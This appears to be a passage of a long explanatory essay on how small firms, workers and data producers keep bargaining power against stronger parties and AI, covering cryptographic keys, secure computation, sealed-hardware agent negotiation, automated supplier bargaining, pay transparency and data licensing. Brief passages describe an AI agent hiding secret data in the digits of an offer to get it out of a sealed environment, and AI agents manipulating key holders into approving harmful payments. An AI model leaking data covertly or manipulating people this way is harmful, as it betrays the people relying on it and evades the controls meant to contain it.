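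Physical presence protects workers less than it seems to. Somebody had to be in the shop to bake Mrs. Fields' cookies, but many people could do the baking once the system made the decisions. A person who follows an AI's instructions on site may have a secure job and still, like one of the nine managers, have a share of 1.1. Presence gives leverage when it is combined with something a replacement would lack, such as the trust of regular customers.

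Experience with unusual cases protects workers less than they might think. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant for customer support helped most with moderately rare problems, which individual workers had seldom met but for which the system still had enough data. A problem that each worker sees once a year comes up thousands of times a year in a company with thousands of workers. The system lacks enough data only on cases that are rare across the whole company, and an owner will not pay much each year for knowledge needed once a decade, unless a mistake would do serious damage.

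Chatterji and colleagues suggest that expertise specific to one firm might become especially valuable as general AI spreads, because workers can supply the context that AI lacks. They add that employers can only imperfectly separate this expertise from their employees. The pump-seal firm's foreman has such expertise, since he can hear when a press is about to jam. He may be unable to describe the sound, but an AI system might be able to learn it from a microphone and a record of past jams.

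The firm owns its plant, so unlike the café manager, it can refuse to let anyone install the microphone. But the manufacturer may require live data from the press as a condition of the order, perhaps to monitor quality. If the firm agrees without charging for the data or limiting their use, the manufacturer could use the data from the first order to copy the foreman's skill.

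## What can keys and cryptography protect?

The pump-seal firm's curing recipe would be worth $200,000 to the manufacturer, but the firm cannot easily sell it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The firm could describe only the recipe's results to the manufacturer's agent, but then it would sound like every other supplier who claims to have a secret recipe. If one such claim in ten is true, the agent would pay at most $20,000 for a recipe it has not seen. If sharing the recipe would cost the firm $50,000 in lost business, there is no sale, and the two sides miss out on a combined gain of $150,000.

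A non-disclosure agreement helps only a little. The firm would have to notice that the manufacturer was using the recipe, prove where it came from, and pay for a lawsuit against a much larger company.

A key avoids this problem because its holder can prove they have it without showing it. Signing keys come in pairs, a private key that the holder keeps and a public key that anyone can see. The buyer sends the holder a fresh random number, the holder signs it with the private key, and the buyer checks the signature with the public key. The buyer now knows the holder has the private key but still cannot produce the holder's signature. The holder can also approve payments or start a machine by signing.

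Arrow's paradox still applies to whatever the key locks. A hospital can prove that it holds the key to an archive of scans, but this does not prove that the scans are any good. Once the hospital unlocks a file, the buyer can keep a copy. A key therefore gives lasting bargaining power only if the other side keeps needing new approvals, as with payments or access to a running system.

### A key as a veto

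The holder of a key can stop a deal, much as the chef could in Hart and Moore's yacht example. What this veto is worth depends on the cost of replacing whatever the key locks. Suppose the archive is worth $1 million to a company that trains diagnostic software, and the company could collect equivalent scans elsewhere for $300,000. It will never pay more than $300,000 for access. If granting access costs the hospital nothing, an equal split gives the hospital $150,000. In general, the holder gets

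½ × min(V, R),

where V is what the asset is worth to the buyer and R is the cost of replacing it. If an AI agent finds a way to generate equivalent scans for $40,000, the hospital's share falls to $20,000, although its key is as secure as ever.

Several people can share a key so that none of them can use it alone. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line starts. If the key is 7, the line might rise by 3 with each step, and three holders would receive 10, 13 and 16, its heights after one, two and three steps. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. A single holder has only one point, and a line through it could start at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one share gives no hint of the key. Using a curve instead of a line makes it necessary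 for three or more holders to agree.

The number of people who must agree affects both the bargaining and the risks of loss and theft. Suppose access is worth 100 to a buyer who has no substitute, and three people each hold one share. The table splits the 100 using the Shapley value, as in the café example, and assumes that each holder, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 10% chance of giving it to a thief.

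| Holders who must agree | Buyer's share | Each holder's share | Chance that the key survives losses | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 75 | 8.3 | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 50 | 16.7 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 25 | 25 | 72.9% | 0.1% |

When all three must agree, they get 75 between them, compared with 50 for someone who holds the whole key. But there is a 27% chance that a lost share locks the archive permanently, and each holder is tempted to hold out for more. When any two are enough, a tough buyer can make the holders compete to sell and pay much less than 16.7 each. The theft figures understate the risk if the holders are alike, because an AI agent that finds an argument that works on one will try it on the others.

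### Bids that nobody sees

In secure multiparty computation, computers calculate with shares of a secret without putting the secret back together. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, reports its first large-scale practical use, in Denmark in January 2008. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, several thousand farmers grew sugar beet for Danisco, the only Danish sugar producer, under contracts that entitled them to deliver beets. They needed a national market for these contracts so that production could move to where it paid best. But a grower's bids suggest how profitable his beets are, and Danisco could have used that knowledge in its next negotiation with him.

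Each grower stated how much he would buy or sell at each possible price. Software split every figure into three shares, one for each of three computers run by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers. Suppose that at a certain price one grower wants to buy 40 tonnes and another wants 25. The first grower's shares might be 45, 50 and 55, which lie on a line that starts at 40, and the second's might be 22, 19 and 16, on a line that starts at 25. Each computer adds its two shares, which gives 67, 69 and 71. These lie on a line that starts at 65, the total demand. The computers can therefore find the total without any of them seeing either bid.

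To find the price, the computers check whether demand exceeds supply at a starting price, reveal only the answer, and then try a higher or lower price. Twelve checks are enough to search 4,000 possible prices. In one result published in ERCIM News, growers wanted to buy 2,349 tonnes and sell 2,057 at 199 kroner. No other price brought demand and supply closer together, so all trade would take place at 199 kroner.

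The growers' bids stayed hidden from Danisco, the other growers and the organisers. The growers still had to trust the software, and to trust that no two of the three groups (Danisco, the association and the researchers) would pool their shares to read the bids. But Danisco was still the only company that would buy the beets, which gave it a much larger advantage than seeing the bids would have.

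Bogetoft and Nielsen's *Efficient and confidential reallocation of contracts* suggests also using the technology for negotiations. The pump-seal firm and the manufacturer could each enter a price and learn only whether they have a deal. Both would still misstate their limits to try to get a better price, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, and some worthwhile deals would fail. But the firm would benefit in later negotiations, because the manufacturer would never see its price and so couldn't use it as the starting point for its next demand.

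### Proving a rule without showing it

A party that announces a fixed rule for a deal may reveal the costs behind the rule. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how to commit to any mechanism and run it without disclosing it or needing a mediator. Participants can still verify the outcome and check that the mechanism gives them the promised incentives, such as a reason to be honest.

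The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend wants to prove that they differ. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

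Now suppose the pump-seal firm wants to sell its order at a fixed price of $82,000. It puts this figure in a digital commitment, which works like an envelope that the manufacturer cannot open and whose contents the firm cannot change. The firm proves that the envelope contains a fixed price. The manufacturer then reports the most it is willing to pay, knowing that its answer cannot change the price. If the answer is at least $82,000, the firm opens the envelope and sells at that price. If it is less, the firm proves, without opening the envelope, that the price inside is higher.

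The manufacturer has no reason to understate its value, because this could lose it the order but could not lower the price. The firm can't hear a report of $100,000 and then claim that its price was always $99,000. If there is no deal, the manufacturer learns only that the price was higher than its report. In this simple version, however, the firm learns what the seals are worth to the manufacturer. Both sides also have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs, and they need a court or other authority to make sure the firm delivers the seals.

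Hidden rules help whoever sets them, usually the stronger party. Committing to a high price is more attractive to a seller that can do so without revealing its costs, as it is when contracts execute automatically. The weaker party gains one protection, because it can check that honesty is its best policy even if it could not have understood the whole rule. But a rule can reward honesty and still leave an honest party with almost none of the surplus.

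### Letting an agent look and then forget

Sealed prices do not help the firm sell its recipe, because somebody has to read the recipe to judge its worth. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to AI agents inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

Both sides first inspect the program that will run in the environment, and the chip signs a statement that it is running exactly that program. The firm's agent brings the recipe and the manufacturer's agent brings a budget. Inside, the agents can examine the recipe and bargain over it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which uses this scheme to test AI negotiators, the environment releases the recipe and the payment commitment in a single transaction once the agents agree. If they do not agree, the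 environment erases what they have seen.

With the figures above, an equal split would set the price of the recipe at $125,000, and each side would gain $75,000. The scheme makes the sale possible but does not guarantee an equal split, because the price still depends on each side's outside options, patience and ability to commit. After the sale, the manufacturer has the recipe permanently.

The hardware can fully protect only inventions below a certain value. If breaking into it would cost the manufacturer $1 million, a recipe worth $200,000 is safe, but one worth $3 million may not be. Stephenson and colleagues show that even above the limit, disclosing part of an invention is better than disclosing nothing. They also find that budget caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the gains when agents make mistakes. If the manufacturer caps its budget at $150,000 and the firm's agent must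 refuse anything below $90,000, any price they agree on will fall within that range, even if an agent misjudges something inside the environment.

The manufacturer's agent has read everything, but the recipe stays hidden from the manufacturer unless it pays. The firm has to trust the chip's maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and whoever checked the program. That program must also control what leaves the environment, because an agent could hide part of the recipe in the exact digits of an offer such as $104,327. Allowing only a few round prices is safer. The firm's own agent cannot see the chip it runs on, so it has to rely on evidence from others, and a fraudster might tell it that an ordinary computer is a sealed one.

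### Getting around the lock

A stronger party can bypass the cryptography by manipulating the person who holds the key. It can threaten to cancel all future orders, or it can be friendly and persuasive, like the chatbots that got people to disclose personal data. It may not even have to ask for the key, because if an agent presents a harmful payment as routine and the holder approves it, the signature is still valid. Splitting the key, limiting spending and requiring a delay before large transfers all make this harder, and the delay gives the holder time to ask someone else.

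The result of a deal can also reveal the figures that the calculation kept secret. Suppose the firm and the manufacturer use secure computation to trade at the midpoint of their prices. If the firm entered $80,000 and the final price is $86,000, the firm knows that the manufacturer entered $92,000. The manufacturer can work out the firm's figure in the same way. The Danish auction revealed much less, because thousands of growers contributed to one price. Two parties could instead fix a price in advance, such as $82,000, and have the computers reveal only whether both accept it. None of these methods prevents an agent from inferring the firm's costs from other suppliers' data.

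Flaws in sealed hardware are dangerous because every chip of the same design has them. The stronger party may also own the data centre and have months to study the machine undisturbed. One precaution is to split the secret between chips from different makers, so that a single flaw does not expose it.

The law can help or hurt the holder. A court may order a hospital to unlock its archive, or a supply contract may require the firm to deposit its keys with the manufacturer. A firm that depends on one customer can hardly refuse such a term. But a large and reliable penalty for breaking into sealed hardware makes an attack more expensive. If the break-in costs $1 million and the expected penalty is $2.5 million, the $3 million recipe is safe too, because stealing it would cost $3.5 million. Small firms benefit from such penalties only if they can detect the break-in and afford to go to court.

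### The state of cryptography in December 2026

All of these tools depend at least partly on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and AI systems have become very good at solving mathematical problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks its researchers found in 2026 with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

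On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new post-quantum cryptography standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. They concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new quantum attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly than expected as one kind of lattice gets larger, and the group expects others to improve the attack. It does not apply to unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may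 offer attackers less to exploit.

Other findings have more immediate consequences, but their details are secret. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods and to remove several older methods, some of which protect ordinary websites.

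On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

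No official statement names the weakened methods, so outsiders have had to guess. Steven Bellovin infers from the NSA's guidance that some elliptic curves, which protect much of today's web traffic, are no longer strong enough (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). Since the guidance still accepts the older method RSA with long keys, he thinks AI has probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, which RSA relies on being hard. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, is more cautious and advises assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, as reported in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

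There is more agreement about the replacements. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that this assurance seems to cover only Anthropic's published research, but the two companies have since said that the secret findings do not affect the standards either. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) rejects the idea that the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work on those foundations and co-founded a company that sells encryption. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) is surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to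 break all of them, and building systems in which a broken method is easy to replace.

AI may even make cryptography stronger. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Codes that survive AI's attempts to break them would deserve more confidence.

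The danger to a weaker party in a negotiation depends on how long its secret must be kept. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. Suppose the curing recipe will be valuable for another 15 years, and someone can break today's encryption ten years from now. A rival who copied the encrypted file this year could then use the recipe for its last five valuable years, and better encryption next year would not protect that copy. The lowest price the firm would accept for this month's order needs protection only until the deal is done. A signing key is also easier to protect, because the firm can replace it before anyone can forge its signature. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, advise ordinary users to keep their software up to date. This is practical for a small firm too, though its old machine controllers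 may never get an update.

Shamir's method of splitting a key protects it from anyone with too few shares, even if they can solve any mathematical problem, because those shares leave every possible key equally likely. The weak points are the people who hold the shares and the ordinary encryption that usually protects the shares while they are being sent.

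## What have small firms, workers and data producers gained by withholding information?

Small firms usually protect what they know by choosing whom to tell and when, rather than by using cryptography. A start-up with a new chip design needs money, a factory and customers. A large electronics company can provide all three, but it may also be able to copy the chip.

### Investors who could copy the invention

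Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008), in *Swimming with Sharks*, studied when young firms take that risk. They followed 701 American technology start-ups through their funding rounds from 1979 to 2003. All the start-ups had professional investors, so they probably had some choice of investor. Venture capitalists profit mainly when the start-up succeeds, while a corporate investor may care more about access to the start-up's technology. The former head of the investment arm of Sun, a computer maker, told the researchers that the interests of corporate investors and start-ups are "seldom, if ever, aligned".

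Corporations took part in about one funding round in five, and 55% of the start-ups had a corporate investor at some point. Start-ups were more likely to accept a corporate investor when they needed a lot of money, when they worked in an industry where manufacturing mattered or trade secrets protected inventions well, and in later rounds. By a later round, more of the technology is inside a finished product, and earlier investors can help resist pressure from the corporation. Strong patent protection in an industry made no clear difference. Katila and colleagues suggest that patents reassure the start-up but put off a corporation that hopes to learn from it.

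A start-up's need for money affected its probability of a corporate deal more than its means of protection did. An increase in the amount of money needed raised that probability by 10%, while increases of the same statistical size raised it by 4% for later timing and 2% for trade secrecy.

Some start-ups seem to have won better terms because they could say no. One corporate investor said his firm did not ask for exclusivity or unusual rights to information, because leaving these out put entrepreneurs at ease. Another start-up got a large company to resell its product but refused to let the company invest or join the board. But these are individual cases, and the statistics cover which investors start-ups accepted, not whose inventions were copied or who earned more.

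Withholding information can also deprive a start-up of the investor that may understand its product best. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, analysed 1,646 start-ups that received funding in the 1990s. They found that a start-up was less likely to get money from a corporation that sold products in the same industry if the law protected inventions weakly, but more likely to if protection was strong. Their explanation is that the corporation will not invest before it sees the invention, and the entrepreneur is afraid to show it when protection is weak.

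### Getting paid after telling the secret

An inventor can sometimes tell a buyer everything and still get paid. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, consider an inventor who has little money and an invention that is easy to copy and has no legal protection. They find that she can expect a sizable share of its market value if she reveals it before negotiating. The buyer still has a reason to pay because she could tell its competitor, even though Arrow's paradox suggests that a buyer who has seen an invention will pay nothing for it.

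Suppose the pump-seal firm shows its curing recipe to the manufacturer. The recipe is worth $200,000 to the manufacturer if no competitor has it. If a competitor gets it too, each earns only $60,000 from it, so the competitor would pay the firm up to $60,000. The manufacturer therefore does best to offer the firm $60,000 not to share the recipe with anyone else. The firm then gains nothing by going to the competitor, and the manufacturer keeps $140,000 instead of $60,000.

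Anton and Yao later described this as a credible "blackmail" threat. It fails if competition would wipe out both companies' profits from the recipe, because the competitor would then pay nothing for it. It also fails if the firm has signed an exclusive agreement before showing the recipe, or if the competitor's AI system can work out the recipe unaided. A firm that depends on the manufacturer's orders may not dare to make the threat.

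In Anton and Yao's model in *The Sale of Ideas* (2002), the inventor instead reveals only part of the idea to two competing buyers, who can use that part for free and then bid for the rest. She also puts some of her own money at risk to make her claims credible.

Suppose the information a seller has already disclosed gives a buyer a 40% chance of a successful product, and she says the rest would raise it to 80%. The buyer offers her $300,000 if the product succeeds, but she must pay $200,000 if it fails. If she is telling the truth, she expects to gain 0.8 × 300,000 − 0.2 × 200,000, or $200,000. If she has nothing more to disclose, she expects 0.4 × 300,000 − 0.6 × 200,000, which is zero, so she has no financial reason to bluff. Without the penalty, a bluffer would expect $120,000, and buyers would have to guard against people with nothing to sell.

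An inventor who cannot put up $200,000 has to prove herself by revealing more of the idea, which leaves her less to sell. Anton and Yao conclude that spending everything on developing an invention can be a mistake. She may do better to approach buyers earlier or find a venture capitalist first. She can also take the risk in another form, such as a low salary with stock options.

*Little patents and big secrets* (2004), also by Anton and Yao, concludes that when legal protection is limited, inventors protect large advances mainly through secrecy. To get a patent, an inventor has to explain how the invention works, and the more valuable the invention is, the more a competitor gains from reading the explanation.

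### Merchants on Amazon

A merchant who sells through Amazon can't withhold sales data from Amazon, because every sale takes place on its site. Amazon also sells goods there, in competition with the merchants. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments* (2022) that Amazon's retail business used sensitive data from 800,000 active sellers in the EU to decide which products to launch, what to charge, which suppliers to choose and how much stock to hold.

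Vestager worried that Amazon could take fewer risks than its competitors. Suppose a merchant spends $2,000 testing each of ten products, and only one sells, earning $50,000. The merchant makes $30,000 overall. If Amazon sees the sales figures, offers the same product and takes half of the business, the merchant makes $5,000, and Amazon has spent nothing on the nine failures.

In *Antitrust*, the European Commission (2022) recalls its preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in France and Germany and that its use of merchants' non-public data distorted competition. Amazon later offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022 without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon may no longer use this data for its own retail business. The ban covers totals as well as individual sellers' figures, and it applies to Amazon's software as well as its employees.

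An independent trustee monitors Amazon's compliance, and merchants can complain if they suspect a breach. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Antitrust*, a repost of the Commission's press release, the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking its promises, without proving that it violated competition law. The promise about data lasts five years, while a similar ban in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms, has no end date.

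Amazon still holds the data, so merchants now depend on the rule and its enforcement instead of on secrecy. A merchant would find it hard to spot a breach, since Amazon might have chosen the same product based on public reviews and sales rankings, which the commitments let it use. The announcements describe Amazon's duties but not their results, so they don't show whether merchants earn more.

Besides its data, Amazon has the advantage of deciding whose offer appears in the Buy Box, the panel that lets a customer buy with one click. The Buy Box accounted for over 90% of transactions, and the Commission dealt with it separately from data. Amazon must treat all sellers equally when it picks the offer, a duty that lasts five years, and must show a second offer if its price or delivery is different enough, a duty that lasts seven. Merchants would have needed both protections even if their sales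 figures had been completely secret.

### Suppliers who were too small to bother with

Many of Walmart's suppliers used to be protected, perhaps without noticing, because hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost Walmart more than it saved. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about 20% of the company's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation.

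Suppose negotiating a $20,000 contract would lower its price by 3%, or $600. Walmart won't negotiate if that takes $1,000 of a human buyer's time, but it will if software can do the job for $20. The software gives Walmart a reason to test how low a price the supplier will accept, even though the supplier's costs are still secret.

Walmart uses software from a company called Pactum, which negotiates with suppliers by chat. The published results nearly all come from Walmart, Pactum or people who quote them:

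| Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Walmart gained 2.8–6.8% in profitability on each deal (2021) | Pactum's co-founder |
| 64% of 89 suppliers reached a deal in a three-month pilot | An article co-written by a Walmart executive |
| Over 2,000 suppliers, average saving of 3% (2023) | Pactum |
| Payment terms extended by 35 days on average | A packaging company's blog, citing the article |
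| About 75% of suppliers preferred the software to a person | News report |
| More than 50 companies, with $55 billion of spending (undated) | Pactum |

The first figure comes from an interview in Fortune (2021). Packative, the packaging company, reports the pilot results and the payment terms. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* adds that the 2023 contracts covered equipment Walmart uses, not goods it sells. Revilla and Saenz found that Walmart has since moved on to replenishment terms for some goods it sells. The latest trade reports contain more about the number of users than about results. Procurement Magazine (2026) confirms that Walmart uses the software at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts, and Pactum says that the manufacturer Honeywell has run more than 2,500 negotiations with it and improved its payment terms by 10%.

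A 3% saving for the buyer can take a large part of a supplier's profit. A supplier that makes 10% on a $20,000 contract earns $2,000, so a 3% price cut costs it $600, or 30% of that profit. If the supplier must also wait 35 days longer to be paid and borrows at 10% a year, it loses almost $190 more.

This assumes that the supplier gets nothing in return. Some suppliers may have traded a discount for something they valued more, which a standard contract never let them do, and about a third of those approached did not agree to a deal. Suppliers' preference for the software doesn't show that they gained from it. They may like getting quick replies and being able to negotiate at all, and people with weaker agents in Anthropic's trading experiment did not notice that they got worse prices. A fair test would compare suppliers' profits before and after, which none of these figures do.

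### Past pay and colleagues' pay

An employer who knows an applicant's current pay can guess the lowest offer they would accept. About 20 American states therefore bar at least some employers from asking applicants what they earn.

Suppose an employer would gain $80,000 a year from a new worker. Half of the applicants earn $50,000 now and half earn $60,000, and each will move for slightly more. An employer who knows each applicant's current pay offers just above it. If a ban on asking about pay keeps the employer from finding out, an offer just over $60,000 attracts everyone and leaves a profit of about $20,000 per applicant. An offer just over $50,000 attracts only the lower-paid half, for an average profit of about $15,000 per applicant. So the employer makes everyone the higher offer, and the lower-paid applicants get about $10,000 more than they would have without the ban. If more than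 two-thirds of applicants earned $50,000, the employer would make the lower offer instead, and the ban would not raise anyone's pay.

The evidence suggests that hiding past pay helps workers. In *Perpetuating Inequality* (2020), James Bessen, Chen Meng and Erich Denk found that after bans on asking applicants about their past pay, pay rose by about 5% for people who changed jobs, with larger rises for women (8%) and Black workers (13%) in that group. Employers also stated pay more often in their advertisements. Benjamin Hansen and Drew McNichols found a much smaller change across the workforce, with women's earnings rising by about 1% relative to men's. The two results are compatible because most people do not change jobs in a given year.

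An experiment on an online job market gives stronger causal evidence. Moshe Barach and John Horton hid applicants' past wages from a random set of employers. Those employers considered more applicants and looked at them more closely, apparently because they had partly relied on past wages as an easy way to judge ability. They hired people whose past wages were 13% lower on average, and applicants who bargained with them got better deals.

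Withholding past pay is harder for an applicant acting alone. In a survey by Amanda Agan, Bo Cowgill and Laura Gee, a quarter of workers said they would disclose their pay even if nobody asked. Well-paid applicants have good reason to do so, and the more of them disclose, the more silence suggests low pay. In a separate experiment with hundreds of recruiters, the three researchers found that recruiters thought less of applicants who kept quiet and judged them to be in a weaker bargaining position. Banning employers from asking about past pay reduces the pressure to disclose but doesn't end it, and an employer's AI agent could still estimate past pay from job titles and published salary ranges.

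Employers know what each worker earns, but workers usually don't know what their colleagues earn. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) found that wages fell by about 2% after American states passed laws protecting workers' right to ask each other about pay.

The reason is that open pay makes it easier for an employer to refuse requests for higher pay. Suppose a firm pays ten people $60,000 each, and an applicant worth $80,000 a year to the firm asks for $70,000. If pay is secret, the firm can agree and still gain $10,000. If the other ten will find out and demand the same, agreeing costs the firm another $100,000 a year, so it refuses, and the applicant has good reason to believe that it won't give in.

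Wages fell least in occupations where many workers belong to unions. Union members already bargain together, so even without transparency a firm has less room to raise one member's pay without raising the others'. Transparency can raise pay when it lets workers compare employers. Cullen's later review, *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (2024), found that such comparisons encourage workers to seek better-paid jobs and make employers compete harder.

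A 2023 EU directive combines the two approaches. It bars employers from asking applicants about past pay, requires them to tell applicants the starting pay or its range, and lets workers ask for the average pay of colleagues who do similar work. Member states had to put it into national law by June 2026. Judging by the American evidence, the first two rules should strengthen individual applicants' bargaining position, while the third could make employers less willing to grant exceptions.

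### Writers, publishers and AI companies

AI companies need a lot of text, pictures and other data, but they seldom need any particular person's. They can therefore make similar suppliers compete with each other, as the café owner could with two managers who knew the same neighbourhood.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, add that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Producers have earned money mainly where something limited competition, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting useful insights from large numbers of documents. AI removes much of that difficulty, and Vincent and colleagues expect producers to keep more secret or produce less in response.

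In their view, publishing everything would not make things more equal, because the companies with the most capital can make the most use of public information. AI companies face a similar problem, since competitors try to train on the output of the leading models.

Some owners of large collections have licensed them to AI companies. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that its own parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20–25 million a year, which is less than 1% of the newspaper's revenue.

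These sums went to companies that control a lot of material and can afford to sue. Reddit keeps the money for posts that its users wrote without pay. Book authors have sometimes been able to choose whether to license their work. In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins asked some of its authors to license their books to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author. Each author had little power to ask for more, because their book was one among thousands.

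Withholding works only if others can't get the material anyway. Websites have long listed the pages that crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages, should not copy, but a crawler can ignore the list. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare, which handles roughly a fifth of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each visit.

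Blocking an AI company's crawler does not stop the company from getting copies another way. In a lawsuit in October 2025, Reddit claimed that it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could read, and that the post's contents appeared in answers from the AI company Perplexity within hours. Publishers also had trouble refusing Google, because in 2025 it used the same crawler for its search results and its AI summaries. A newspaper that blocked the crawler would have disappeared from Google's search results.

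### When the data are already taken

The largest known payment came from a lawsuit over books that an AI company had already copied. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but most were excluded because the settlement covered only books that met certain conditions, such as timely copyright registration.

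The authors had bargaining power because of the damages a court could award them. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies without permission, which for 480,000 books would come to $72 billion. Even a small chance of losing that much was worth paying a lot to avoid.

But the judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on the books was lawful, as was buying printed copies and scanning them. He objected to the library of pirated files. Under that ruling, an AI company can buy a second-hand copy instead of a licence. If the copy costs $20, an author negotiating over future training can bargain for only about $20, however much the book improves the model. Another judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote in the same week that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing works. The value of withholding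 a published book therefore depends heavily on which view prevails.

Unpublished material gives its owner a stronger bargaining position than published material, because nobody can buy a copy in a shop. Future articles give a publisher some of the same advantage, since an AI company may already have the publisher's archive but cannot yet have articles that haven't been written.

### Selling together

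Vincent and colleagues propose that data producers bargain as a group by giving their information to a trusted organisation, rather than keeping it to themselves or making it public. The organisation would release the information on agreed terms, which could cover pay, permitted uses and reports on what the AI company does with the data.

Suppose four publishers have similar archives. The first archive an AI company gets is worth $10 million to it, the second adds $5 million, the third $3 million and the fourth $2 million, for a total of $20 million. Assume each negotiation splits the gain equally.

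| How the publishers bargain | Each publisher gets | The AI company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with each treated as the last to sign | $1m | $16m |
| All together | $2.5m | $10m |
| One sells first, the other three together | $3m for the first, about $1.7m for the others | $12m |

If each publisher negotiates alone and expects the others to sign, its archive adds only $2 million, and it gets half of that. If they negotiate together, they bargain over the full $20 million. But the company can break up the group by paying one publisher to sell first. Once it has one archive, the other three add $10 million instead of the $18 million they would add without it, so the company pays them $5 million instead of $9 million. It can offer the first seller $3 million, more than that publisher would get in the group, and still pay less in total. If all four try to be first, they each end up with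 about $1 million.

A binding agreement not to sell separately would solve this, but producers outside the group could still free-ride. A fifth publisher could wait for the group to win good terms and then ask for the same, without having paid for lawyers or lost income during a boycott. Vincent and colleagues mention free-riding only in passing. They focus more on competition law, because independent businesses that agree on prices or refuse to sell may be breaking it. They ask regulators to say clearly that joint bargaining with AI companies is allowed, but concede that sellers' groups could become harmful cartels.

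Employees have an advantage here, since American competition law largely exempts unions. In their summary of the proposal, Vincent and colleagues cite the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as an example of bargaining over AI. After actors struck for nearly four months in 2023, film studios agreed to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica of them and to pay for using it. The studios could not easily do without the actors, who were also withholding their work on every current production. A group of novelists who only refuse to license old books puts much less pressure on an AI company.

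Substitutes weaken even a united group. If the AI company can get $16 million of the $20 million in value from older copies and synthetic data generated by AI models, the four publishers have only $4 million to bargain over and get $500,000 each. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies would still lose eventually, because people who earn nothing from their information will produce less of it, and models will run short of new material. But that loss comes slowly and falls on all AI companies, so no single company has much reason to pay more now to prevent it.

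Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms, such as search engines and social networks, to negotiate with news publishers over payment for news, and let publishers bargain together without breaking competition law. These platforms' use of news differs from AI training, but it raises the same question of which side needs the other more. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and publishers lost the readers those sites used to send them.

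## What have small states gained by withholding data and know-how?

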